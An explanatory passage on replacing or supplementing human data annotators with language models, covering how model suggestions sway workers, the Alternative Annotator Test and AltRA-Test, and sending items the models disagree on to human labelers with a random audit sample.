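The suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they would otherwise have missed, and so improved some of the labels. The study can't show whether they did, because the themes were subjective and had no answer key. But the change was large enough to alter a conclusion. The number of excerpts in which the majority found that someone had based a vaccine decision on data rose from four without suggestions to 19 with a list of them.

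Preference workers would probably be influenced too, although the study didn't test them. The safest order is to record the worker's own choice before showing the model's. If the worker then changes their mind, the project should store both answers but use only the first to measure agreement or test the model.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

A developer who wants to replace people needs a fairer standard than perfect agreement with them. Calderon and colleagues proposed one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The test asks whether the model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does:

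1. Several people and the model label the same sample of items.
2. Leave out one person, and compare that person's labels and the model's with the labels of everyone else.
3. Count how often the model is at least as close to the others as the omitted person is, and how often the reverse is true.
4. Repeat this for each person, and check statistically whether the model does at least as well, with a small allowance because it is cheaper.
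5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara label 100 pairs, and we compare the model's labels and Ana's labels with those of Ben and Cara. The model is at least as close to Ben and Cara as Ana is on 88 pairs, and Ana is at least as close as the model on 84, with ties counting for both. The model has done slightly better than Ana, and the comparison is then repeated for Ben and for Cara. Across ten datasets and six models, the team found that models can sometimes replace people.

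The method needs the same people to label every item, which crowd projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each item, replacing one with the model's, and comparing agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human ones. If people agree with each other on 73% of pairs and with the model on 76%, a mixed panel of three has an average agreement of (73% + 2 × 76%)/3 = 75%. This is no lower than the all-human 73%, so it supports replacement, subject to a statistical test. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

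Faults in the human labels affect both tests. A model will pass more easily if the workers are careless or if it shares people's preference for confident answers. If some workers secretly copied the model's labels, the test partly compares the model with itself. The developer should therefore use qualified, supervised workers. The developer should also repeat the test after changing the model, the guideline or the kind of prompt.

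### Sending disputed items to people

Language models can replace part of the crowd by labeling the easy items, while people label the items on which the models disagree, since people often disagree on those too.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and would normally buy three human labels for each. Several models label all of them and disagree on 1,500. People then label those 1,500 and a random 300 of the 8,500 on which the models agree, three times each. This takes 5,400 human labels instead of 30,000.

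The random 300 are essential because the models can all give the same wrong label. If people overrule the models on 24 of them (8%), the rate among all 8,500 is probably between 5% and 11%. A developer may accept that rate in training data. For a test set, or for questions where a mistake could hurt someone, people should label every item.

Crowd workers may be the wrong people to label the disputed items. In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, Gini impurity among crowd workers was 14 percentage points higher on the texts the models disagreed on most than on those they disagreed on least. A specialist may settle such items better than three more crowd votes, which may only record the same confusion. Whoever labels them shouldn't see the models' answers first. The disputed items should also be mixed with the random sample so that annotators can't tell which ones the models disagreed on.

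This division suits projects with a written standard. If a developer wants to know what users like, a model can only predict their answers, and the predictions vary too little. In Jin and colleagues' sample, two models disagreed on 7% of pairs, while two people disagreed on 22%. A developer who kept the labels the models agreed on would lose much of the variation in taste the project was meant to record. For those projects, models can still remove duplicate prompts or check whether an output contains the five ideas the user asked for, while people say which output they prefer.
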